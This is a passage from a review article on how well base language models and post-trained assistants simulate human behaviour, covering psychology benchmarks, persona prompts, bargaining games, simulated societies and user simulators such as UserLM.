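Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. They report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values. The average d was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. The Qwen2.5 base model with 72 billion parameters performed best overall.

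The format of the prompt doesn't explain the result. Assistants normally receive text in a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Binz and colleagues left this template out for their main results, but the instruction-tuned models did even worse with it. People who use an assistant through an ordinary chat window will therefore probably see a bigger loss than the main results show.

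Post-training doesn't have to do this damage. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, even on new tasks. Other researchers have begun to act on the finding. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes fourteen models fine-tuned from base models on experimental data.

### Why narrowing is not the only cause

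Narrowing alone could raise the negative log-likelihood. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. The table shows three models of these people. Accuracy is how often the model's most likely answer matches the person's.

| Model's prediction for A and B | Negative log-likelihood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40, the same as people | 0.67 | 60% |
| 90/10, narrowed | 0.98 | 60% |
| 20/80, shifted towards B | 1.05 | 40% |

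The narrowed model is overconfident, so it has a higher loss. But A is still its most likely answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy falls only if post-training changes which answer is most likely, as it does in the bottom row.

Binz and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on the experiments with a fixed set of choices, and found that the post-trained models were less accurate too. So narrowing can't be the only cause, though it may still account for much of the damage. The accuracy result also deals with the doubt about SimBench, where a base model could do well on divisive questions by spreading its guesses evenly, because that doesn't help a model name the answer a person will choose. The base models must have learned something about people's behaviour that the assistants had lost or no longer used.

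Normative shift is the obvious candidate explanation, and the results by type of experiment partly support it. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports the study's average gaps as 0.18 for language experiments, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. In reasoning experiments, people use rules of thumb and make predictable mistakes, while developers reward models for correct answers. It makes sense that this training would make models worse at reproducing those mistakes.

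The gap in language experiments is harder to attribute to correctness. Some of these tasks have right answers, like the one with "seaplane", but in others people name whatever word comes to mind. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well here because they are models of human language, and that post-training moves them away from that purpose. If so, part of the gap reflects a general decline in the ability to continue human text, and has little to do with correct or approved answers. Researchers could test these explanations by looking separately at the trials where people made mistakes. If normative shift is the main cause, most of the assistants' disadvantage should come from those trials.

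### The gap in newer models

The gap between base models and their instruction-tuned versions has grown with each generation of Qwen models. The average d was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Newer assistants aren't necessarily worse simulators than older ones, because the base models kept getting better at predicting people and the assistants may have improved too, only more slowly. But the wider gap does mean that instruction tuning removes an increasing part of the predictive ability that pretraining provides.

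Binz and colleagues think that developments in post-training are responsible. This fits the large jump between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but the trend comes from a single family that may not be typical, so it needs checking in others. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measures how uniform models' answers are when they answer each of 200 questions ten times. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant's answers counted as homogenised on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for its base model. The figure was 5.5% for a Llama assistant and 1.0% for a Mistral assistant. Both are smaller models, and the comparison doesn't include their base models, so it can't show how much post-training changed them. Still, the Mistral assistant's answers were as varied as the Qwen3 base model's by this measure, which shows that severe narrowing isn't inevitable.

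### Do personas help to predict individuals?

Many Psych-201 transcripts come with facts about the participant, so Binz and colleagues could test persona prompts on a large scale. They put a short made-up interview before the transcript, in which the participant gave their age, gender, nationality and education, along with any available clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results. If persona prompts work for individuals, the interview should help the model predict that person's responses.

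Personas hardly helped. Their effect ranged from a slight loss (d = −0.02) to a slight gain (d = 0.02). Base models and assistants gave similar results, so assistant training doesn't explain why personas fail here. Personas helped no more in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour and telling the model that the participant is eight years old ought to help.

However, by the middle of a session, a model in this test has seen dozens of the participant's own responses, which probably reveal more about how they will act than their age or nationality does. The test shows that a persona adds almost nothing to such a record. A synthetic survey respondent has no record, so a persona could still be useful there, at least for getting a group's average right. For individuals, the digital twins in the previous section suggest that even much richer profiles give only a modest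 improvement. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) similarly reports that, in surveys, the best language model predicted individuals' answers no better than simple statistical methods, such as a lookup by demographic group, and usually did worse.

SimBench has a related test of groups. When Hu and colleagues asked about a specific group instead of the whole population, the scores of all five top models fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were, but only 1.2 for men and women. Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differ most, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

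### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

The benchmarks differ most importantly in how the researchers obtained the assistants' predictions. Binz and colleagues used the probability that each model, base or assistant, gave to the participant's responses. Hu and colleagues did this only for base models and had assistants state percentages instead. When they also tried using the assistants' probabilities, every assistant they tested scored much lower, many of them far below zero. If they had used probabilities throughout, base models would probably have outscored assistants on SimBench too.

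They had a good reason not to, since they wanted to see each type of model at its best. The percentages an assistant states show what it knows about people, while its probabilities show how it would behave if it had to answer as one of them. The gap between the two can be large. *When Synthetic Users Fail* compares both methods on the same survey questions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance that is zero for identical distributions. On the General Social Survey, the divergence was between 0.011 and 0.023 when models stated a distribution and between 0.056 and 0.090 when they gave single answers. On the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, it was about 0.04 for stated distributions and between 0.23 and 0.38 for single answers.

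Which benchmark is more relevant therefore depends on the use. A researcher who wants to know how a population will split can ask for percentages, and a large assistant is then the better choice on average. But a simulated customer or a character in a simulated town has to take one action at a time, so an assistant playing that role can't just report a 30% probability of accepting an offer. A program could choose at random using that probability, but this becomes awkward when the next step is a sentence instead of an option on a list.

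The benchmarks also require different knowledge. To do well on SimBench, a model needs to know how common each answer is in a group. On Psych-201, it needs to pick up one person's habits over a session, such as a tendency to repeat whatever worked last time.

The subject matter differs as well. SimBench leans towards surveys. The top assistants did best on these and scored lower when people had to choose between gambles or decide who should die in an accident. Psych-201 consists of experiments, many of which involve choices like these. Both collections include data from the Moral Machine, a website about dilemmas for self-driving cars. Researchers could run both methods on those dilemmas, with the same base models and assistants, to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

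Finally, the two comparisons use some different models. The pairs on SimBench come from older generations such as Qwen2.5, for which the gap on Psych-201 is only 0.04. The advantages of asking for percentages could easily mask a loss that small. Binz and colleagues found the larger gaps in Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, which SimBench did not include.

### Differences between simulated people

A silicon sample can have the right spread of answers and still consist of a thousand copies of the same person. Suppose people are asked twice which colour they associate with the word "obligation". If everyone picks a random colour each time, the answers will vary widely, but the people will not differ from one another in any lasting way, as they would if each person gave a colour of their own both times.

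Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used this idea to measure the effect of preference training. They tested five pairs of open 7-billion-parameter models. In most pairs, both models had learned to follow instructions, but only one had also gone through preference training, using judgements from either people or another AI. The study therefore isolates a later stage of post-training than SimBench and Psych-201 do.

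They created 150 simulated people and had each of them name a colour twice for each of 199 words. For every word they calculated how far apart a person's own two colours were on average (internal variation) and how far apart the colours of different people were (population variation). Their measure of diversity is

|internal − population| / √2

A population of identical people who answer at random scores near zero, because one person's answers vary as much as answers from different people. Real people scored 15.82 on average, so the variation within individuals and the variation between them were about 22 units apart.

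None of the models came close to this. In a regression across the models, preference training lowered diversity by a further 0.5 or so on the same scale. The effect was statistically clear but small compared with the gap between the models and the human score, so most of that gap existed before preference training. It is uncertain whether the base models had it too, because the only one tested, a Llama model, gave too many invalid answers to be included.

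In a second task, the simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. From the answers, Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of, for example, a penguin or Abraham Lincoln. Among real people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the models' probability by about 0.08. A few models without preference training reached the human level, but the models generally did not show more diversity about politicians than about animals, as people did. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may take particular care over how models talk about politics.

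The Gemma pair was an exception in both tasks, because under some settings its preference-trained version was at least as diverse as the other model in the pair. All the models were small, so it is unclear whether the result applies to large ones.

Murthy and colleagues also tried several ways to increase diversity. Personas with a race, gender, home town, age and job increased it less than putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question. Scrambled text contains no information about people, so researchers should be wary of judging a silicon sample by how varied it looks.

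### How much the loss matters

The effects in Psych-201 are small by the usual standards, under which a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the losses followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random result from an assistant is worse than a random result from its base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Even the d of 0.16 for Qwen3.5 would raise this only to about 55%.

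The loss is more serious than it looks from these numbers, for two reasons. First, some people and experiments are far easier to predict than others, and this variation makes d smaller without making the assistant any better. Second, the direction is very consistent, and consistent errors don't cancel out. If an assistant makes each simulated person slightly too rational, simulating ten thousand people instead of a hundred won't reduce that error.

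For a researcher choosing a model today, though, other factors, such as size, may matter more than post-training. On SimBench, the difference between small and large models was often greater than the average effect of post-training. A large assistant that states percentages is likely to predict a population better than a small base model, even though post-training made the assistant's predictions somewhat worse.

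The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison between the leading closed assistants and their base models. The developers have not released those base models, so nobody outside the companies can test them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score on SimBench, but its base model might have scored higher or lower. Binz and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights.

Recent work does show that leading assistants still have the symptoms. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, had frontier models simulate the participants in 15 social science experiments and compared the effect sizes with the real ones. The average error in Cohen's d was between 1.25 and 3.90, which is very large, since most effects in such experiments are well below 1. Too little variation between the simulated people can produce errors of this size.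 If two groups differ by half a point on a scale and people's answers have a standard deviation of 1, then d is 0.5. A model that reproduces the half-point difference exactly, but whose answers have a standard deviation of only 0.2, will produce a d of 2.5.

Ye and colleagues blame the problem on training that rewards helpful and socially desirable answers. Their own model, Chiron, which they trained to match human averages and spreads, had an error of 0.22. This shows that a language model can learn to avoid the problem. It doesn't show that assistant training caused the problem, because Chiron was trained on human data that neither an ordinary assistant nor its base model receives.

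## Bargaining games and simulated societies

Social scientists were simulating societies long before language models. In an agent-based model, each simulated person follows a few simple rules, such as joining a riot once enough neighbours have joined, and the researcher watches what the group does. Agents built on language models could also talk and respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule. But these simulations are only useful if the agents behave as people do over many rounds. They have to remember who cheated them, retaliate, bluff, and sometimes still disagree after a discussion. Developers reward assistants for being helpful and agreeable, which prepares them poorly for most of these behaviours.

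### Smallville

The best-known early example is Smallville, a video-game town with 25 inhabitants, all controlled by ChatGPT. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, gave each inhabitant a one-paragraph biography and a memory stream, which is a running list in plain English of everything the agent has seen and done. The list soon grows too long for a prompt. When an agent has to act, the program therefore scores each memory on three qualities, adds up the scores and gives the model only the top memories:

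- Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the agent last used the memory.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the memory forms. Cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation.

The agent also reflects two or three times a day. The model reads the latest 100 memories, picks three questions about them and writes down conclusions, which become memories too. Without reflection, an agent called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he ran into most often, but with it he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. To plan the day, the model sketches it in five to eight parts, then divides these into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, which the agent can abandon if something happens.

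To test the design, Park and colleagues had 100 people rank the agents' answers to interview questions by how believable they were. Agents with the full design ranked first, and removing reflection, planning and observation one after another lowered the ranking each time. The researchers also ran the town for two days after giving one agent, Isabella, the idea of a Valentine's Day party. Twelve other agents heard about the party, and five of them came.

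The agents could clearly remember and coordinate, but there was no real town to compare them with, and a believable character can still behave unlike a real person. Park and colleagues noticed one such problem. Other agents suggested that Isabella's party include a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. These ideas didn't suit her character, but she rarely said no, and over time she took on the others' interests. Park and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning had made the agents too cooperative, though they didn't test this with a base model.

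### A thousand interviewed people

A second project compared simulated people with real ones. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. They repeated the survey, test and games two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own responses were. To simulate each participant, the researchers put the whole interview into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

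Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reports that the original agents reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. In a later revision using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, agents given interviews got 69.4% of the answers right. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers, so the figure comparable to the original 85% is about 87%. Agents given only demographic information got 60.4% right, hardly better than always guessing the most common answer (59.3%).

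The interviews did not help with the economic games, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about contributing to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents with interviews predicted people's choices with an average error of 0.28, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The agents' average choice in each game was also closer than people's to the choice that earns the most money, a distortion that the researchers call hyper-rationality. Richer profiles did not reduce this distortion, though they reduced the other seven that Park and colleagues measured.

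The simulation therefore failed on the tasks that most resemble social life. Each simulated person also answered without interacting with the others, so even a perfect score would not have shown that they could form a realistic society.

### Predicting a bargaining decision

All these agents were assistants, so the results can't show whether a base model would have done better. Shapira and colleagues made that comparison for multi-round games, using 120 pairs of base models and assistants from 23 model families and 10,050 decisions by real people.

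The human decisions came from four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which loses value each round. In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer about a product over 20 rounds, and the buyer must judge whether to trust them. In negotiation, the players haggle over a price and can walk away to trade with someone else. The fourth kind consists of two matrix games, in which each player chooses between two options and a table gives the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different options.

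Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100, and Bob's money loses 20% of its value each round. Alice first offered him $20, which he refused, and then she rejected his proposal of an even split. Now she offers $45. Even if Bob could get $50 by waiting another round, it would be worth only $40 to him now, so the sensible choice is to accept. But a person who resents the first offer might refuse.

To predict Bob's decision, the researchers give the model the rules, his role and the conversation so far. The prompt ends with an unfinished line of computer code, in which the next word has to be the decision. They don't let the model write anything, and only read off the probability that it assigns to each possible next word. If "accept" gets 54%, "reject" gets 36% and other words share the remaining 10%, the prediction is

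p(accept) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60

The researchers record an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. For each kind of game, they then calculate the correlation between a model's predictions and what people did across all decisions. Within each pair, the model with the higher correlation wins.

| Game | Human decisions | Wins for the base model | Wins for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
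| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues had excluded about half of the 480 possible comparisons, because at least one model often failed to produce a decision word or because neither model's predictions reached a correlation of 0.3. With every pair included, base models still won 380 to 100.

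The gap between base and assistant models also grew with model size. In bargaining, the correlation between predictions and people's choices was 0.39 for the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and −0.27 for the assistant version, so the assistant tended to give higher chances of acceptance to offers that people refused. Even the base models were not good predictors. None reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation, and a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about 20% of the variation in people's choices.

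Correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the predictions. If an assistant overestimated the chance of acceptance by 20 points for every offer, its correlation would not change. The assistants must therefore have misjudged which offers people accept, but the test doesn't measure whether they also overestimated acceptance overall.

### Prompts don't close the gap

In the main comparison, assistants received the prompt in a chat template and base models received it as plain text. Base models still won about 5 to 1 when both received plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both received the assistant's chat template, even though the base models hadn't been trained on it. The difference in format therefore doesn't explain the result.

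Shapira and colleagues also varied the instructions in bargaining and negotiation. Base models still beat assistants 100 to 6 when the prompt described the player as selfish, which suggests that the assistants' problem isn't merely that they expect everyone to be nice. Base models also won 102 to 4 with an "emotional" persona that acted on gut feeling. Across the ten prompts that produced enough usable data, they won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Four other prompts failed, mostly because base models seldom produced a decision word without the strict format.

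### Where assistants predict better

The result reverses when players have no shared past. On 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, assistants won 57 comparisons to 14 (4.1 to 1) and were ahead in all 12 types of game. They also won 62 to 28 (2.2 to 1) at predicting choices between two lotteries, where there is no opponent. The table shows the same reversal within the longer games.

| Game | Round one (base model : assistant) | Later rounds (base model : assistant) |
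|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 : 61 | 82 : 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 : 39 | 56 : 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 : 30 | 31 : 8 |

Shapira and colleagues see this as a normative shift. People's choices in one-shot games follow theory fairly well, correlating at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The assistants' predictions were closer to this equilibrium (an average correlation of 0.41) than the base models' were (0.28). Assistants therefore predict people better than base models do when people follow theory, and worse once grudges and reputations start to matter. General damage from post-training is a less likely explanation, because it should make assistants worse than base models in every kind of game.

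But "normative" can mean either rational or socially approved, and the two can conflict. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is to defect, while most labellers would presumably approve of cooperation. Shapira and colleagues measured a shift towards the equilibrium. This suggests that assistants expect people to be more calculating than they are, which fits the hyper-rationality in the study of 1,052 people and would explain why a "selfish" persona didn't help. The shift is much weaker evidence that assistants expect people to be kind.

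Post-training might also make a model worse at picking up patterns from a long record of someone's behaviour. Base models outperformed post-trained models on Psych-201 too, where the models see such records. We can't use the games to separate this explanation from normative shift, because the history becomes informative in the same rounds in which people start to depart from textbook strategy.

Everyone in these games played against language models. In the first three games, participants saw only a name such as Alice for their opponent, and in the matrix games they knew the opponent might be artificial. Their choices were real, but the results may not carry over fully to a society of people, because two people bargaining with each other may get angrier, or settle sooner, than a person facing a polite language model.

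### Predicting a move and making one

A simulation needs agents that act, whereas Shapira and colleagues tested only prediction. In theory the two are closely related. The probability of a whole sequence of moves a₁ to aₙ is

p(a₁, …, aₙ) = p(a₁) · p(a₂ | a₁) · … · p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

If a model predicted each of these probabilities exactly, a program could sample each move from them, and each possible game would occur as often as it does among people.

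Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, doubt that a predictor can stand in for a participant. They argue that cooperation is only a problem for someone who could gain by cheating, and that a model trained to predict text has never had anything to gain or lose. The formula is a partial answer, because a perfect predictor would reproduce the behavior of people who have something at stake without having anything at stake itself. But real models are far from perfect, and an agent with no interests of its own may go wrong in situations its training text doesn't cover.

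Small errors also build up once agents respond to one another. Suppose two people are four points apart on a six-point scale of opinion, and in each conversation both move towards the other by 5% of the gap. After ten conversations they are still 1.4 points apart. If a simulation has them each move by 10% instead, they end up 0.4 points apart, close to consensus. That error would be hard to notice in a single conversation.

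Base models might lose some of their advantage in a full simulation. Keeping up a conversation for days is harder than predicting the next word of a fixed transcript, and base models already struggled when the prompt lacked a strict format.

### Do simulated groups agree too easily?

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the most careful test of this, compares simulated groups with real ones. In the study, 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four discussed controversial statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified". Each person privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, wrote public posts, chatted with each of the other three in turn and then gave a final private rating. The researchers built a digital twin of each participant from that person's demographics, first rating, reasons and first post.

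In one version of the test, a twin read the real people's messages and wrote only the next one. In the other, the twins talked to each other, so each new message followed ones the twins had written themselves. Errors were consistently larger in the second version, as one would expect if mistakes build up.

Chuang and colleagues measured convergence by how much the standard deviation of opinions within a group changed during the discussion. For private ratings, it fell by 0.10 among real people and by 0.34 among twins run by a small Llama assistant. The twins' public posts also converged more than people's, by 0.18 against 0.08, but that difference is small compared with the reported uncertainty. The twins responded too strongly to their partners' opinions and often gave up extreme positions. For example, one participant distrusted the mainstream news throughout, but the participant's twin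 said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

A group can also appear to agree when it doesn't. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes a 1993 study by Prentice and Miller in which students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with alcohol, so a drinking culture persisted even though many students were privately uncomfortable with it. If a simulation records only public statements, researchers can't distinguish this kind of false consensus from real agreement. In *DEBATE*, the twins' private ratings converged too, so their agreement was not only public.

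The study by Chuang and colleagues doesn't show that safety training causes the excessive agreement. Their "base" model was already an assistant before they fine-tuned it on the human discussions, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of assistant training. The fine-tuning brought convergence much closer to the human level (0.11 for public posts and 0.06 for private ratings), so the problem is at least partly fixable. The researchers also fitted a classic formula in which people move towards a weighted average of one another's opinions. In public posts it converged by 0.37, more than the Llama twins did, which shows that excessive agreement can arise without politeness or even a language model.

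Other simulations produced more disagreement. In *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025), most models had conformity rates of only 10 to 20%, and some agents kept disagreeing until the end. The amount of agreement seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

### Is safety training to blame?

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of safety training on a group. It repeated a large human Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with nine open models. Each player chose one move per round for all their neighbours in a network, and a player with four cooperating neighbours earned 28 units by cooperating and 40 by defecting. Levels of cooperation differed widely between the models.

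Two of the nine were Llama assistants that had been "abliterated", or modified to suppress refusals. Cooperation developed differently in these groups than in groups run by the original assistants. This suggests that safety training can change how a whole simulated society behaves. But an abliterated assistant keeps most of its other post-training, so it is not a base model, and the modification may have side effects.

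A society of assistants can be less cooperative than a human one. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human results, and on a grid of 625 players its agents cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

Some evidence even suggests that excess cooperation comes from pretraining. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, cited by Downes and colleagues, found that a cooperative tendency in Llama-3-8B was stronger in the base model than in the assistant. This covers only one pair of models and one game, but if assistant training created the tendency, one would expect it to be stronger in the assistant.

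Downes and colleagues' own experiment shows how far agents can take a cooperative role. They told 540 agents, all run by assistants, that groups of four were sharing a limited stock of supplies. In one version, an agent had to take an average of at least 13.75 units per period to survive. Claude Sonnet 4.6's agents took 13.4 on average, and 13 of the 60 went bankrupt. None of the 540 agents planned to take as much as possible whatever the others did, whereas about 30% of people in a similar experiment were free riders. In the simulation, however, taking more supplies would not have harmed anyone. The agents apparently followed the story about sharing instead of the actual payoffs. Because they faced no real conflict of interest, the lack of free riders is only weak evidence of how they would handle one.

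Agents may also agree because they are copies of one another. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that in groups of people and language model agents, a few agents helped people reach a consensus, a moderate share disrupted it, and a large share produced a strong consensus on the agents' terms. The study attributes the agents' influence to the fact that they share a linguistic starting point, which makes their expressions similar, and tend to stick with a choice. A group of base models would also share a starting point, though their answers would probably vary more.

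Simulations also don't always suppress hostility. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), a simulated technology forum had an average toxicity score of 0.143, compared with 0.119 on Voat, the real site it imitated. The researchers had made some agents prone to toxicity, which contributed to the higher score. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), nearly all the models were more toxic than the users they were copying when the prompt included those users' old tweets. Removing safety restrictions doesn't guarantee realism either. The two uncensored models in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) failed to reproduce how hostility was distributed within and between political coalitions.

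There is therefore fairly good evidence that assistants can converge too much, but only weak evidence that safety training causes it. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 recent studies, reaches a similar view. It says that alignment may push agents towards socially approved answers, but that researchers need to test this directly. They could do so by running the *DEBATE* discussions with both the base and assistant versions of Llama. Base models don't reliably keep to a format, so both versions would first need the same light training on how to take turns.

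### Checking the whole society

A simulation can get the overall result right for the wrong reasons. In the human Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and the Llama 4 agents reproduced this curve. But on the grid, individual rates of cooperation had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and only 7 among the agents. People were also more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had just done so, while agents that had defected in the previous round were less likely to.

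Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random. This made the spread of behaviour more realistic in three of the four conditions but didn't correct how the remaining agents reacted to their neighbours.

Whether this matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to forecast the level of cooperation under almost the same conditions may need only the curve. Someone who wants to know what would happen if defectors were fined needs agents that react to their neighbours as people do, because the fine works by changing those reactions. Taillandier and colleagues similarly distinguish between uses. They support using language model agents in games and training exercises, where plausible characters are enough, and accept them for exploring hypotheses if the results survive changes of model and wording. For explaining why something happens in a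 society, they would use the language model only in a limited part of a conventional simulation whose rules researchers can inspect. They think the method cannot yet support precise forecasts, such as predictions of election results.

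## Simulated chatbot users

Companies that build assistants also need simulated people to test and train their products. Many tests give an assistant one complete question, but real users often reveal what they want over several messages. Developers can't rely on replaying old conversations to a new assistant, because once it replies differently, the user's next recorded message may make no sense. Hiring people for every test is slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning can require tens of thousands of conversations. So developers usually have a second language model play the user.

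That second model is typically an assistant with a persona prompt, and it tends to write like an assistant. Real users find typing an effort. They leave things out, phrase requests confusingly and correct themselves later. Post-training rewards complete, well-organised and agreeable text, so an assistant playing a user states its request clearly and goes along with whatever the other side suggests. It also rarely ends the chat, perhaps because users decide when to end the conversations that assistants learn from.

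### Learning the user's side

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model called UserLM specifically to play the user. They took 384,336 English conversations between ChatGPT and real people from a public collection called WildChat, and reversed the usual training:

1. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, for example recommendations of places to see in Algeria. The summaries left out the details, because a model that received every detail would only have to copy them.
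2. The researchers split each conversation into training examples. In each one, the model saw the summary and the conversation so far, and learned to predict the user's next message.
3. After the assistant's last reply, the correct prediction was a special end-of-conversation token, which taught the model when to stop.

If I is the stated intent, u a user's message and a an assistant's reply, UserLM learns

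p(uₜ₊₁ | I, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ, aₜ)

The researchers used perplexity to measure how well UserLM predicted what new users wrote. Perplexity is exp(−average log p), where p is the probability the model gave each word, or piece of a word, in the users' messages. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, the 8-billion-parameter UserLM had a perplexity of 7.42, compared with 36.29 for the Llama 3 assistant of the same size. UserLM therefore typically gave the user's next word a probability of about 13%, and the assistant about 3%.

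Assistant training doesn't explain that gap by itself. The Llama 3 base model that UserLM was made from did slightly worse than the assistant, with a perplexity of 40.86. Neither had much training in writing a chatbot user's messages, which appear only occasionally in a base model's training text.

The differences in behaviour are easier to link to the assistant's role. The table compares UserLM with two assistants prompted to be lazy, make occasional typos and spread information over several messages. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

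| Measure | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | UserLM | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Ending the chat when the real user did | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Staying in the user's role | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Sticking to the original request | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |
| Looking human to an AI-text detector | 0.04 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |

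To test whether a model stayed in role as a user, the researchers had it ask an assistant a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A real user who needed help would be unlikely to know the answer, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time.

### Do better assistants make worse users?

Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse user simulators. GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4o mini at ending chats, staying in the user's role and sticking to the request it was given. The 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant also had a higher perplexity on PRISM than the 1-billion-parameter one (36.29 against 20.80).

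The evidence is more mixed than the conclusion suggests. In both families, the larger assistant scored better on three of the six behavioural measures. On WildChat, the larger Llama base model also had a higher perplexity than the smaller one, so assistant training can't be the only reason larger models sometimes do worse. Among newer models, *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6-Sol passed as human in 10.2% of conversations and the cheaper GPT-5.6-Luna in 4.9%. It seems safer to say that a more capable assistant isn't reliably a better simulated user.

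There is stronger evidence that the effects of assistant training are hard to remove. When Naous and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant the same training as UserLM, its perplexity on PRISM was 27.25. The version made from the base model scored 7.42 with the user's intent in the prompt and 14.92 without it. The assistant version also scored lower for human-likeness on the detector, at 56.5 compared with 80.2 for the base version. The researchers suggest that base models start closer to real users because they learn mostly from human text, while assistants learn partly from synthetic text unlike users' messages. They consider a base model neutral and think developers can train it towards either role, which is one argument for using separate models.

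Starting from an assistant made the simulator slightly better at staying in role and sticking to its request. It also doesn't rule out a good simulator, since several later ones, including the one by Gul and colleagues, started from assistants and still sounded much more natural than an assistant with a persona prompt.

### A harder test, or an unfair one?

Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o, ten times each. It solved 74.6% of them when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. The researchers see the lower figure as a more realistic estimate of how GPT-4o performs with people.

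Most of the drop came from maths, where success fell from 85% to 46%. Solving the maths problems required every piece of information in them, but UserLM revealed only 76.5% of it on average, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o. An assistant can't be expected to solve a problem if the user never mentions one of the numbers. Real users forget things too, but someone who wants the answer will probably supply the missing number eventually.

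The set-up may have made this worse. The researchers discarded any UserLM message of more than 25 words, because longer messages tended to reveal the whole problem. They also stopped UserLM from ending the conversation, although ending conversations at the right point was one of its main strengths.

The programming tasks are a fairer comparison, because both simulators revealed similar shares of the information (76.6% and 79.1%). On these tasks, success fell only from 70% to 63%. Realistic wording may explain only part of this difference, because UserLM also invented extra demands in 45.5% of the programming conversations, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. No people attempted the tasks, so nobody knows which simulator's results are closer to those real users would get. The experiment does show that an assistant's score can depend heavily on which model plays the user.

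### Comparisons with real users

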